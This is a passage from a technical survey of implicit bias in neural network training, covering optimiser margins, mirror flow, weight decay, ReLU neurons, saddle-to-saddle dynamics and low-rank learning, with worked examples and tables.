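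Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest l2 margin, Signum and Adam the largest margins relative to the biggest weight, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern was the same with plain ReLU. The theorem would extend to ReLU if each neuron's set of active examples eventually stopped changing, but these sets did not appear to stop changing in the experiments.

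In a diagonal network of any depth, keeping the largest weight small amounts to keeping the largest coefficient small. Sign descent from near zero therefore fits b1 + 2 b2 = 2 with (0.67, 0.67), where gradient flow would find the sparse fit (0, 1). Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, point out that the margin description therefore misses the effect of depth on training. A coefficient b built from N equal weights grows at a rate proportional to b^(1 − 1/N) under sign descent and b^(2 − 2/N) under gradient flow. The exponent for sign descent is always below 1, so the coefficient leaves the saddle at zero in a bounded time however small it starts. Under gradient flow, this time grows without limit as the starting value shrinks.

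Jacobs and colleagues also found that the effect of depth depends on how weight decay is applied. Adding the penalty to the loss produces stronger sparsity in deeper products. AdamW instead applies the decay separately from the gradient step, and sign descent with this form of decay needs more depth before it produces sparse solutions.

### Mini-batches can break the full-batch result

The sign of an average gradient can differ from the average of the signs. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two inputs, (1, −ε) in the first class and (ε, −1) in the second, with 0 < ε < 1. The first full-batch sign step from zero is in the direction (1, 1), which separates the two inputs.

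Now suppose each step uses one example. Both inputs have the sign pattern (1, −1), so every step adds or subtracts a multiple of (1, −1), and the classifier always has the form c(1, −1). Its output is c(1 + ε) on both inputs, so it can never classify both correctly, whatever the step sizes and the order of the examples.

Plain stochastic gradient descent does not have this problem, and with small enough steps it still approaches the l2 maximum-margin direction. For linear classifiers trained by normalised steepest descent, Li and colleagues proved two remedies, both with step sizes that shrink over time. The first is strong momentum, which averages over the batches before taking the sign. If β is the share of the running average that carries over at each step, the guaranteed margin is

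γ − 2(1 − β) m (m² − 1) R,

where γ is the largest possible margin, m is the number of batches per pass and R bounds the l1 norm of the inputs. With ten batches per pass, β must exceed about 0.999 for this to be positive on any dataset. The bound is cautious: in a simulation with 200 examples in batches of 20, normalised gradient descent came close to the maximum margin with β = 0.99.

The other remedy is variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the pass. It recovers the full-batch margin γ for every batch size, but its guaranteed rate is slower.

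Without either remedy, training can succeed and still select a different classifier. Li and colleagues analysed data in which each input is a positive multiple of a coordinate vector that identifies its class. With one example per step, sign descent and normalised gradient descent both drive the loss to zero. Their limiting direction depends on how many examples each class has but not on the lengths of the inputs. The maximum-margin solution does depend on those lengths, but the class counts don't affect it because repeating an example doesn't change the margin.

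### Muon gives up some of the bias towards low rank

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so making the others equally large does not increase the norm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies the consequences for spectral gradient descent, a version of Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network started near zero, spectral gradient descent increases all the singular values at the same speed instead of learning the largest first, so training no longer passes through a sequence of low-rank matrices. A target singular value μ is reached after a time proportional to √μ. For target values 4, 2 and 1, these times are in the ratio 2 to 1.41 to 1, so the smallest is learned first.

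The choice of optimiser changed the selected solution in a task with seven input sources and seven output domains. Each source had its own encoding of the same four numbers, and each number had to produce the same output vector whatever the source. A shared 64 × 64 layer connected the sources to the outputs, and training covered only two output domains per source. Stochastic gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared layer of approximately rank 4 and was also correct on the pairs left out of training. Spectral gradient descent found a layer with a much higher effective rank and did poorly on those pairs. Training a two-layer transformer with the full Muon optimiser gave a similar result.

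Muon can also do better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Dragutinović and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it was the stronger feature, and the networks trained with SGD concentrated on it. Those trained with Muon did better because they learned the digit's shape at the same time. With a faint pixel, however, the SGD networks relied mainly on shape and reached a higher peak accuracy than the Muon networks.

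## When can the selected solution be described by one penalty?

For some models, training always selects the fit that minimises a function of the coefficients that does not depend on the data. Such a function is called an exact penalty. The distance from the starting point is an exact penalty for plain linear models, and the sinh potential is one for diagonal networks. Both exist because gradient flow on the weights acts as mirror flow on the coefficients. General matrix products do not have this property, and even a single ReLU neuron has no useful exact penalty.

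### Mirror flow selects the closest fit

Choose a strictly convex function R of the coefficients b, the potential. Mirror flow obeys

d∇R(b)/dt = −∇L(b), or equivalently db/dt = −(∇²R(b))⁻¹ ∇L(b),

where ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives of R, known as its Hessian. If R(b) = ‖b‖²/2, this is ordinary gradient flow.

The potential also defines a kind of distance, the Bregman divergence

D_R(c, b) = R(c) − R(b) − ∇R(b)·(c − b).

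D_R(c, b) measures how far R(c) lies above the tangent plane to R at b, so it is positive unless c = b. For R(b) = ‖b‖²/2, it is half the squared Euclidean distance between c and b, but in general D_R(c, b) and D_R(b, c) differ.

Now train a linear model by mirror flow from b(0), and suppose that the coefficients converge to a fit c at which R is differentiable. The loss gradient always lies in the span of the inputs, so ∇R(c) − ∇R(b(0)) lies there too. Any other fit has the form c + z, with z at right angles to every input, and therefore ∇R(b(0))·z = ∇R(c)·z. Substituting this into the definition gives

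D_R(c + z, b(0)) = D_R(c, b(0)) + D_R(c + z, c).

The last term is positive, so c is the fit with the smallest divergence from the start. This is the Pythagoras argument used for plain gradient descent, with the divergence in place of Euclidean distance. It works for any differentiable loss that depends only on the predictions, but it assumes that training converges to a fit.

For example, the entropy R(b) = Σ b_j (log b_j − 1) is a potential for positive coefficients. Its gradient has entries log b_j, so on the toy equation b1 + 2 b2 = 2, mirror flow can change (log b1, log b2) only by multiples of (1, 2). Starting from (1, 0.01), mirror flow ends at (1.93, 0.04), whereas plain gradient flow ends at (1.20, 0.40). The divergence from the starting point is 0.36 for the mirror flow solution and 1.11 for the gradient flow solution, because raising a coefficient from 0.01 to 0.40 adds more to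 the divergence than raising one from 1 to 1.93.

### When gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow

Suppose that each coefficient is a function of the trained weights, b_i = G_i(w), and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇G_i. Gradient flow on w changes b at the rate

db/dt = −J Jᵀ ∇L(b).

For this to be a mirror flow, JJᵀ must equal the inverse Hessian of some potential.

One obstacle is that different weights can give the same coefficients but different matrices JJᵀ. In the model b = u² − v², the weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give b = 0, but JJᵀ is 8 for the first and 32 for the second. But gradient flow conserves the product uv, so it cannot reach both pairs of weights from the same start. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies when conserved quantities like this one let us write the motion in terms of b and the starting weights alone.

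Even then, the inverse of JJᵀ may not be a Hessian. A matrix-valued function ρ(b) can be a Hessian only if the derivative of ρ_ij with respect to b_k equals that of ρ_ik with respect to b_j, and most fail this test. Gerbelot and colleagues give the example ρ = I + bbᵀ, which fails because the derivative of ρ_11 with respect to b_2 is 0, while that of ρ_12 with respect to b_1 is b_2. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (2026) also distinguishes mirror flow from the weaker property that the motion depends only on b.

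Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a condition that removes both obstacles. A parameterisation is commuting if, for every pair i and j and all weights w,

∇²G_j(w) ∇G_i(w) − ∇²G_i(w) ∇G_j(w) = 0.

In words, moving the weights along ∇G_i for a while and then along ∇G_j gives the same weights as making the two moves in the opposite order.

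Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to b_i. Training moves the weights along −g_1∇G_1 − … − g_d∇G_d. If the order of moves along the different ∇G_i does not matter, the weights depend only on the totals μ_i, where μ_i is minus the integral of g_i over time. A small increase in μ_j changes b_i at the rate ∇G_i·∇G_j. This rate is symmetric in i and j, so b is the gradient of some function Q(μ). If the gradients ∇G_i are linearly independent, Q is strictly convex, and we can invert the relation to get μ = ∇R(b) for a convex R. Since dμ/dt = −∇L(b), the coefficients follow mirror flow with potential R. μ starts at zero, so b(0) minimises R, and the selected fit minimises R among all the fits.

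R depends on the parameterisation and the starting weights but not on the data or the loss. The theorem requires commuting, linearly independent gradients and a technical condition on how long the separate movements can continue. Li and colleagues also used Nash's embedding theorem from geometry to prove a converse, that every mirror flow arises from gradient flow on some commuting parameterisation.

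Entrywise squares, b_i = w_i², satisfy the condition. The gradient of b_i has only one nonzero entry, 2w_i, and the second derivatives of b_j involve only w_j, so both products above are zero when i and j differ. With positive starting weights, b_i = b_i(0) e^(4μ_i), and inverting this gives

R(b) = ¼ Σ b_i (log(b_i/b_i(0)) − 1),

a version of the entropy. The same reasoning covers every model in which each coefficient has its own weights, including diagonal networks of any depth.

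For convex losses, Li and colleagues also proved convergence under further conditions on the potential. These conditions hold if the coefficients are quadratic functions wᵀA_iw/2, the matrices A_i commute, and the vectors A_iw(0) are linearly independent. Their result removes the convergence assumption from the 2020 theorem on the model b_j = u_j² − v_j².

The theory applies only to gradient flow. Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note that steepest descent in other norms, such as sign descent, has no comparable description of the selected solution.

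### Why a matrix product fails the condition

Let X = UUᵀ, where U is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows r_1 and r_2. With respect to (r_1, r_2), the gradient of X_11 = r_1·r_1 is (2r_1, 0), and the gradient of X_12 = r_1·r_2 is (r_2, r_1). For these two gradients, the left-hand side of the commuting condition is (−2r_2, 2r_1), which is zero only if U is zero.

A short calculation shows why this rules out a potential. Suppose U starts at I and moves along the gradient of X_11 for time ½ log 2, which doubles its first row, and then along the gradient of X_12 for time log 2. Making the same two moves in the opposite order gives a different result.

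| Order of the two movements | X_11 | X_12 | X_22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_11, then X_12 | 6.81 | 4.69 | 3.81 |
| X_12, then X_11 | 8.50 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

We can produce these movements by training on the loss −X_11 and then on −X_12, or in the reverse order. The loss gradients add up to the same total in either order, so a mirror flow would end at the same matrix. No single potential can describe both runs. Gerbelot and colleagues compare the non-commuting case to parallel parking, where a driver shifts a car sideways by combining movements in other directions.

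Li and colleagues proved that every open set of weights contains a starting point from which gradient flow on X = UUᵀ is not a mirror flow for some loss function that changes during training. This does not rule out mirror flows in special cases. If the loss depends only on the diagonal entries of X, the gradient of each entry changes a different row of U, so the movements commute.

Commuting is sufficient for mirror flow but may not be necessary. If mirror flow holds from every starting point and for every time-varying loss, any extra movement caused by the order of the steps must leave b unchanged. Li and colleagues conjectured that this weaker condition is also sufficient.

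### Weight decay changes the potential

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, added an explicit penalty λ(t)h(w) to the loss, with a strength λ that can vary over time. They treated h as one more coefficient. If it commutes with the others and meets the same conditions as before, gradient flow becomes

d∇R_t(b)/dt = −∇L(b),

where the potential R_t depends on the total penalty strength applied so far.

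The diagonal model b_j = u_j² − v_j² with weight decay λ(u_j² + v_j²) shows how this works. Let Λ be the integral of λ over time. Weight decay multiplies both u_j and v_j by e^(−2Λ), so

b_j = 2α² e^(−4Λ) sinh(ν_j), with ν in the span of the inputs.

This is the usual formula with α replaced by αe^(−2Λ). Weight decay therefore acts like a smaller initialisation, and the effect remains after we switch it off. In the toy equation, training from α = 1 without weight decay ends at (0.394, 0.803). If we apply λ = 0.01 until time 115 and then remove it, the effective scale is 0.1 and training ends at (0.097, 0.952). If we never remove it, the minimum is at (0, 0.9975), which is correctly zero in the first coordinate but does not quite satisfy the equation.

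The selection theorem assumes that weight decay stops at a finite time and that training then converges to a fit. That fit minimises the potential as it was when weight decay stopped. A separate theorem proves convergence for convex losses if the potentials satisfy the conditions used without weight decay and do not decrease as decay accumulates. Commuting quadratic models with weight decay satisfy these conditions if the gradients of the coefficients and of h are linearly independent at the start. For deeper diagonal networks, the penalty that commutes with b_j = u_j^D − v_j^D is a multiple of the D-th powers of the weights, so the theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay.

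In a matrix-sensing experiment, Jacobs and colleagues recovered a sparse matrix by training X = UUᵀ with weight decay and then switching the decay off. Training X directly with an l1 penalty did not recover the matrix. They also fine-tuned an image classifier on ImageNet, switching weight decay off halfway through. Validation accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than with constant weight decay, at a similar ratio of nuclear to Euclidean norm in the attention matrices. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for that network.

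### Mirror flow at a varying speed

A two-layer linear network with one output has coefficients b = Wa, where W is a matrix and a is a vector. From a balanced start, WᵀW = aaᵀ, gradient flow gives

db/dt = −(‖b‖ I + bbᵀ/‖b‖) ∇L(b).

The motion depends only on b, but it is not a mirror flow. If it were, by symmetry we could choose a potential f(r) that depends only on the length r = ‖b‖. Its Hessian has eigenvalue f″(r) along b and f′(r)/r at right angles to b. These would have to equal the eigenvalues of the inverse of the matrix above, which are 1/(2r) and 1/r respectively. The second condition gives f′(r) = 1, so f″(r) = 0, but the first requires f″(r) = 1/(2r).

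Multiplying both values by √r removes the contradiction. They become 1/(2√r) and 1/√r, which match f′ = √r, so the potential is

F(b) = (2/3) ‖b‖^(3/2).

The motion is then a time-warped mirror flow,

∇²F(b) db/dt = −√‖b‖ ∇L(b).

The extra factor changes only the speed along the path. The accumulated gradient stays in the span of the inputs, so the earlier proof still applies and the selected fit minimises D_F(c, b(0)).

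Azulay and colleagues found this form in 2021 but assumed that training converges to a fit. In November 2026, Vega and colleagues proved convergence for convex losses that have a minimiser and a locally Lipschitz gradient. The main difficulty is at b = 0, where the second derivatives of F are infinite. Vega and colleagues therefore require the starting loss to be lower than the loss at b = 0. Because the loss never rises, the coefficients then stay away from b = 0, and the gap to the lowest loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

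For linear regression, they also give the endpoint explicitly. Let b* be the shortest fit and p the part of b(0) orthogonal to all the inputs. Training ends at

b* + p √(‖c‖/‖b(0)‖),

where ‖c‖ is the length of the endpoint, which they obtain from a quadratic equation. Starting the toy equation from (0.1, 0), the network ends at (0.645, 0.678), while plain gradient flow ends at (0.48, 0.76). From (0.001, 0), the endpoints are (0.424, 0.788) and (0.401, 0.800). Both methods tend to the shortest fit as the start shrinks, but the network's error falls only like the square root of the starting length.

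### One ReLU neuron has no exact penalty

In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied a single neuron max(0, w·x) trained by gradient flow from w = 0. They gave the ReLU a positive slope at zero, since otherwise w would stay at zero. If we replace the ReLU with a strictly increasing function, fitting the data exactly requires a specific value of w·x on each example, and training selects the solution nearest w = 0, as in linear regression. With a ReLU, a target of zero requires only w·x ≤ 0, and the example stops affecting training once w·x is negative.

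Their dataset has three examples, and the third contains a number γ that they vary.

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

For every γ ≥ 0, the vectors (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit the data, and the shortest fit is (5, −1, 0). The first two examples initially raise the second weight. If γ is positive, this activates the neuron on the third example, which pushes the third weight below zero. The second weight later falls towards −1 and turns the neuron off on that example, so the third weight stays negative. Vardi and Shamir proved that the third weight ends at 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, about −0.11 for γ = 2 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

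Suppose some function R were an exact penalty. All four endpoints fit all four datasets, and each is the selected solution for one of them, so R must have the same value at all four. Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and multiplying the targets by a positive number rescales it. R therefore also stays constant under many small sideways steps from any nonzero vector. Such steps lead from two nearby vectors of equal length to a common third vector, so R can depend only on length. For γ = 1, each step lengthens the vector by about 0.003%, so repeated steps reach arbitrarily large lengths. R also cannot decrease with length, because (5, −1, 0) must have the lowest value among the fits with s ≤ 0. R is therefore constant except possibly at zero, and it favours no nonzero fit over another. The proof applies to inputs with three or more entries.

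Vardi and Shamir also proved that the selected vector is at most twice as long as the shortest fit. Let w* be any fit. Under gradient flow,

d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σ [max(0, w·x_i) − max(0, w*·x_i)] s_i (w·x_i − w*·x_i),

where s_i is the slope of the ReLU at w·x_i. The ReLU never decreases, so the two differences never have opposite signs, and the distance to w* cannot grow. If training from zero converges to a fit c, then ‖c − w*‖ ≤ ‖w*‖, and the triangle inequality gives ‖c‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖.

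The two results are compatible because an exact penalty must be lowest at the selected solution in every case, however small the margin. At γ = 5, the selected vector is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest fit. This difference rules out the l2 norm as an exact penalty but is well within the factor of two.

Vardi and Shamir found that if the neuron also has a trained output weight v, an exact penalty can express only the balance between v and the length of w. Their proof for this model assumes a property of the endpoints that they checked numerically. Vardi notes that an exact penalty exists if a leaky ReLU replaces the ReLU.

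### Penalties that use the data or the training path

The factor-of-two bound makes the l2 norm an approximate penalty. It can support a bound on prediction error if the minimum-norm fit has a small l2 norm, but it does not identify the solution that training reaches.

A penalty that depends on the data can be more precise. Without restrictions, Vardi and Shamir point out, such a penalty always exists, because we could define it to be 0 at the solution training returns and 1 everywhere else. A useful penalty must therefore be simple to compute before training. For instance, with label noise in a diagonal network, the limiting penalty is an l1 norm that weights each coefficient by the mean square of its input. We can also restrict the data, as the minimum-norm theorem for wide ReLU networks does by requiring orthogonal inputs.

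Sometimes the penalty depends on the path that training took. For a general convex loss, Vega and colleagues describe the endpoint as the minimiser z of

D_F(z, b(0)) + ∫ √‖b(t)‖ ∇L(b(t))·(z − b(t)) dt.

The integral depends on the whole training path, so this formula does not predict the endpoint before training. In linear regression, the integral is the same for every solution that fits the data, so only the divergence affects which one is selected. In diagonal networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the effective starting scales also depend on the gradients encountered during training.

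Describing the training path can be informative even without identifying a penalty. Greedy Low-Rank Learning predicts the order in which matrix factorisation adds directions, and in some cases the endpoint, although general matrix products do not produce mirror flows.

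## Why do different models fit simple parts of the data first?

Diagonal networks, matrix products and narrow ReLU networks often train in a similar way from small starting weights, even though they do not share a single penalty. The loss alternates between plateaus and drops, and each drop adds a coefficient, a singular direction or a group of neurons, depending on the model. This pattern comes from how gradient flow behaves near saddles.

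### Waiting near a saddle

Suppose a two-layer linear network has to reproduce a diagonal matrix with entries s_1 > s_2 > 0. Let a_k be the weight that both layers have in direction k. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

da_1/dt = a_1 (s_1 − a_1²) and da_2/dt = a_2 (s_2 − a_2²).

The gradient vanishes at (0, 0), where the network outputs zero, and at (√s_1, 0), where it computes a matrix of rank 1. Both points are saddles. If both weights start at a small α, the first outgrows the second, as in matrix factorisation. The first reaches 1 after a time of about log(1/α)/s_1, when the second is still only about α^(1 − s_2/s_1), so training arrives close to (√s_1, 0). If a_1 = √s_1 + δ near that point, the linearised equations are

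dδ/dt = −2 s_1 δ and da_2/dt = s_2 a_2.

Near the saddle, the weights move towards it along the first direction and away from it along the second, but their speed along the second is proportional to a_2, which is tiny. The loss therefore hardly changes for roughly another (1/s_2 − 1/s_1) log(1/α) units of time. With s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 1, the squared weights reach half their targets at these times.

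| α | First direction | Second direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 2.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 2.48 | 4.61 | 2.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.78 | 9.21 | 4.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.08 | 13.82 | 6.73 |

The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 1.1 time units in the first direction and 2.2 in the second, whatever the value of α. At α = 0.1 the two rises overlap, while at α = 10⁻⁶ a plateau of about five time units separates them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves the same pattern for two-layer linear networks. Training stays near each saddle for a time that grows like the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, then moves to the next saddle in a time that does not depend on the scale.

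### Small networks inside large ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why training plateaus at solutions that a smaller network could compute. They consider a layer that sums the contributions of H units, each with input weights u_i and output weights v_i. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or one of the parallel attention heads in a transformer layer. They prove that if a network with H − 1 units has a point of zero gradient, a network with H units also has points of zero gradient where it computes the same function.

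One construction copies a neuron and splits its output weight v into γv and (1 − γ)v, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient for each output weight is the same as before, which is zero. The gradients for the two copies' input weights are the old gradient multiplied by γ and 1 − γ, so they are also zero. Another construction adds a unit with zero weights. Fukumizu and Amari found both in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add larger families of constructions for particular types of layer. In a ReLU layer, the copy's input weights can be any non-negative multiple of the original's, and in a linear layer the new unit can combine several existing ones.

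The best fit of a one-neuron network is therefore a point of zero gradient in every wider network. If that fit leaves some error, the point is a saddle in a linear network wide enough to fit the data. In other architectures it is a saddle under mild conditions, but it can be a local minimum when those conditions fail.

Gradient flow also preserves certain relations between units. Two neurons with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way. In a ReLU layer, if all the weights of one neuron are twice those of another, its gradients are also twice as large, so the ratio persists. If the smaller neuron has input weights u and output weights v, the two together output 5v max(0, u·x), which a single neuron could compute. In a linear layer, any linear dependence between units persists. The network's effective width is the number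 of units needed to compute its function, and each independent relation reduces it by one.

If a small push moves a network off a saddle of effective width h and breaks exactly one relation, the network's effective width stays at most h + 1 until it reaches another point of zero gradient. These results hold for any training data and for deep networks, but they do not prove that training takes such a path. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, using calculations near zero for two-layer networks and heuristic arguments for later saddles.

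For ReLU networks on orthogonal inputs, Town and colleagues' theorem covers the whole sequence. They expect it to extend to neurons that share an activation pattern, because such neurons align and behave like a single neuron.

### What counts as simple in each architecture

In a linear network, the weights of every neuron grow fastest along the leading singular direction of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. All the neurons align with this direction, so the weight matrices approach rank 1 although no single neuron dominates. For Gaussian starting weights of size ε, Zhang and colleagues proved that when the component along this direction reaches order 1, the rest is still of order ε^(1 − s_2/s_1), as in the two-direction example.

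Other models learn one unit at a time. In linear self-attention (attention without the softmax), the output is quadratic in a head's input weights, so heads with larger weights grow disproportionately fast. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v², which has the same form as the early growth of weights in a depth-three diagonal network. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first goes to infinity at t = 500, when the second has only reached 0.002. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the first would stay twice as large as the second.

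| Architecture | What makes a function simple | What mainly sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | low rank | singular values of the data |
| Linear convolutional | few kernels | singular values of the data |
| ReLU, fully connected | few kinks | directions in the data (conjectured) |
| Quadratic | few neurons | starting weights |
| Linear self-attention | few heads | starting weights |

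One ReLU dataset has two orthogonal inputs, (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2), with targets 1 and −1. The second input is twice as long, so the neurons that fit it grow twice as fast. Starting from very small weights, the network first learns −max(0, −0.2x_1 + 0.4x_2), which has one kink. It then adds a second kink by learning max(0, 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2).

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped abruptly twice, each time as another singular value of the first layer grew, and the third singular value stayed near zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to tell apart. For the linear network, the singular value that determines the length of this plateau was 1.38 for the digits 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1.

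The distinction between directions and units also predicted how other changes would affect training. Adding neurons to linear networks hardly changed their loss curves, but adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest random starting values tend to be closer together when there are more heads. Making the relevant singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, while linear self-attention kept its plateaus. Learning in stages did not require small starting weights, since linear networks that started from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation also learned this way, but without the opening plateau.

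### Leaving the first saddle in a deep ReLU network

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how gradient flow leaves the saddle at zero in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. While the weights are tiny, their direction settles on an escape direction, along which gradient flow enlarges the weights without turning them. If c is their size along this direction, then

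dc/dt = s c^(L−1),

where s is the escape speed. At depth 2, c grows exponentially. At greater depth, the weights stay small for a time of about c(0)^(2−L)/((L − 2)s). With c(0) = 0.01 and s = 1, growing to size 1 takes a time of 4.6 at depth 2, 99 at depth 3 and about 5,000 at depth 4. Halving the starting weights adds only 0.7 at depth 2, but it doubles the wait at depth 3 and quadruples it at depth 4.

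Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank 1. In layer ℓ, the singular values after the first contribute a fraction of at most order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squares of all the singular values. The ReLU's effect on the layer's values is bounded at the same order, so late layers are also nearly linear.

The first layers can have rank higher than 1. One example is a network of depth 3 trained on eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle, with targets that alternate between 1 and −1. The fastest escape direction with rank-1 matrices has speed √2 − 1, about 0.414. Another direction, with speed 0.5, uses four neurons in the first layer to compute |x_1| and |x_2|, and one neuron in the second layer to output the positive part of |x_1| − |x_2|. Its first weight matrix has rank 2. In experiments that held the length of the weights fixed, wider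 networks found a direction faster than 0.414 more often.

The constants in the theorem are large. For these eight points, if the speed stayed at 0.5 in deeper networks, the bound on the share would fall below 1 only in networks with more than about 115,000 layers. The experiments showed a much stronger effect. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second one appeared towards the end of training.

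Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later escapes gradually raise the bottleneck rank, the smallest k for which the network's function can be computed by first reducing the input to k numbers. They also note that finding the fastest escape direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so gradient descent might need exponentially many neurons to find it in the worst case.

### Low-rank updates with smooth activations

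In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (November 2026), Xu, Yaras and colleagues examined which directions the weight updates use throughout training. Their theorem covers gradient descent on the first layer of a two-layer network with squared loss, a fixed output layer, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The first layer starts as a small multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns. With d inputs and K outputs, the starting weights and the first gradient determine d − 2K directions in which each step changes the weights only by a bounded amount. The bound is small when the gradient is close to rank K and its leading directions have not turned far. With d = 32 and K = 4, most of the training then takes place in the remaining eight directions.

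Smoothness matters because a smooth activation has nearly the same slope for every neuron and example when the weights are small, so the first gradient is nearly a product of matrices of rank at most K. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 however small the weights are, which breaks this structure. In a comparison of six activations, the smooth ones concentrated the updates more strongly than ReLU and its variants.

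In four-layer networks trained on cross-entropy loss, the same concentration appeared with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon, but it was weaker with Adam and Muon. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, after replacing the large hidden matrices with 20 × 20 matrices between two thin ones. Test accuracy nearly matched the full network's when the thin matrices started in the predicted directions, but was considerably lower when they started in random directions. These results show that training can use few directions, but they don't show that it learns them one after another, since all K leading directions may grow together.

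### When the stages blur or disappear

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for training in stages. The weights must start near a set that gradient flow preserves and whose effective width is too small to fit the data. When they leave each saddle, they must be near another such set with only a few more effective units. Large random weights usually violate the first condition. A linear network with one output has no saddle beyond the one at zero, because a single hidden neuron can already compute any function the network can. Tanh networks can violate the second condition. They are nearly linear close to zero, so they develop rank-1 weights, but gradient flow does not generally preserve such weights once the nonlinearity matters.

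Directions with equal singular values grow together, and data without clear structure come close to this case. For example, the two largest singular values of a 100 × 100 matrix of independent Gaussian entries typically differ by about 3%. If both directions start at 10⁻⁶, the second has reached about 0.6 when the first reaches 1.

Large steps have a smaller effect as long as training remains stable. In the two-direction example, each gradient descent step near zero multiplies a_k by 1 + ηs_k. The stability limit at (√s_1, 0) is η = 0.5. With this step size and α = 10⁻⁶, the second weight is about 0.003 when the first reaches 1, compared with 0.001 under gradient flow. With larger steps, a_1 cannot settle near √s_1, so oscillations replace the flat plateau. The choice of optimiser can matter more than the step size, since spectral gradient descent grows all singular values at the same speed.

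Simple parts can also come first without small starting weights or saddles. In the lazy regime, errors along directions with larger eigenvalues shrink faster, but the loss falls smoothly. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that networks with standard random starting weights can learn in order of polynomial degree when the target depends on several orthogonal directions of the input. In *Minor First, Major Last* (2026), the cause is sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss and can amplify features one after another without escaping saddles or starting from vanishing weights.

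Some targets are simple to represent but have no simple part to learn first. One example is the product of k out of D inputs that are independently 1 or −1, because any k − 1 of the relevant inputs give no information about the product. A network needs only about k neurons to compute this product, but Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) proved in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that learning it can require far more independent hidden features at the start of training. For k = 4 and a fixed error in the gradients, the required number grows at least in proportion to D², so multiplying the number of inputs by ten multiplies this lower bound by a hundred. The result applies to an idealised learner whose hidden layer cannot change until the gradients exceed the error.

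### Simple first does not mean simplest at the end

Near a saddle, the direction that grows fastest need not belong to the simplest fit. Take a diagonal network of depth 2 with vanishing starting weights and the equations

b1 + 0.4 b3 = 1,

b2 + 0.32 b3 = 0.8.

The fit (0, 0, 2.5) uses only one coefficient, but training doesn't reach it. The counters that determine when coefficients switch on start with speeds 1, 0.8 and 0.656, so b1 switches on first and fits the first equation. By then the counters for b2 and b3 have reached 0.8 and 0.656, and they continue at speeds 0.8 and 0.256. b2 therefore switches on next, and training ends at (1, 0.8, 0). Training added one coefficient at a time, yet it ended with two where one would have been enough. The final fit is the simplest if simplicity is measured by l1 norm, which is 1.8 instead of 2.5, but not if it is measured by the number of coefficients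 used.

In diagonal networks, coefficients that have become nonzero can also return to zero. Zhao and colleagues note that Greedy Low-Rank Learning therefore does not carry over to these networks. For fully connected linear networks, the sequence of saddles that training approaches is not known in general. For example, a network with ten directions to learn has 120 rank-3 solutions with zero gradient, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to determine which of them training approaches.

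Training can also stop at a solution that is too simple to fit the data. In Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, early alignment leaves a ReLU network computing a straight line, which one neuron could represent, although fitting the three points takes two neurons.

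## Does the selected solution explain accuracy on new data?

In matrix sensing with enough random measurements, the selected solution does explain accuracy on new data. Gradient descent on an overparameterised product, started from a small initialisation, comes close to the true matrix and therefore predicts new measurements accurately. For most other models, accuracy also depends on whether the implicit bias suits the data, so knowing which solution training selects is not enough to explain it. Some selected solutions predict badly, and others predict well but give different predictions after small changes to the input.

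### Measurements that preserve low-rank matrices

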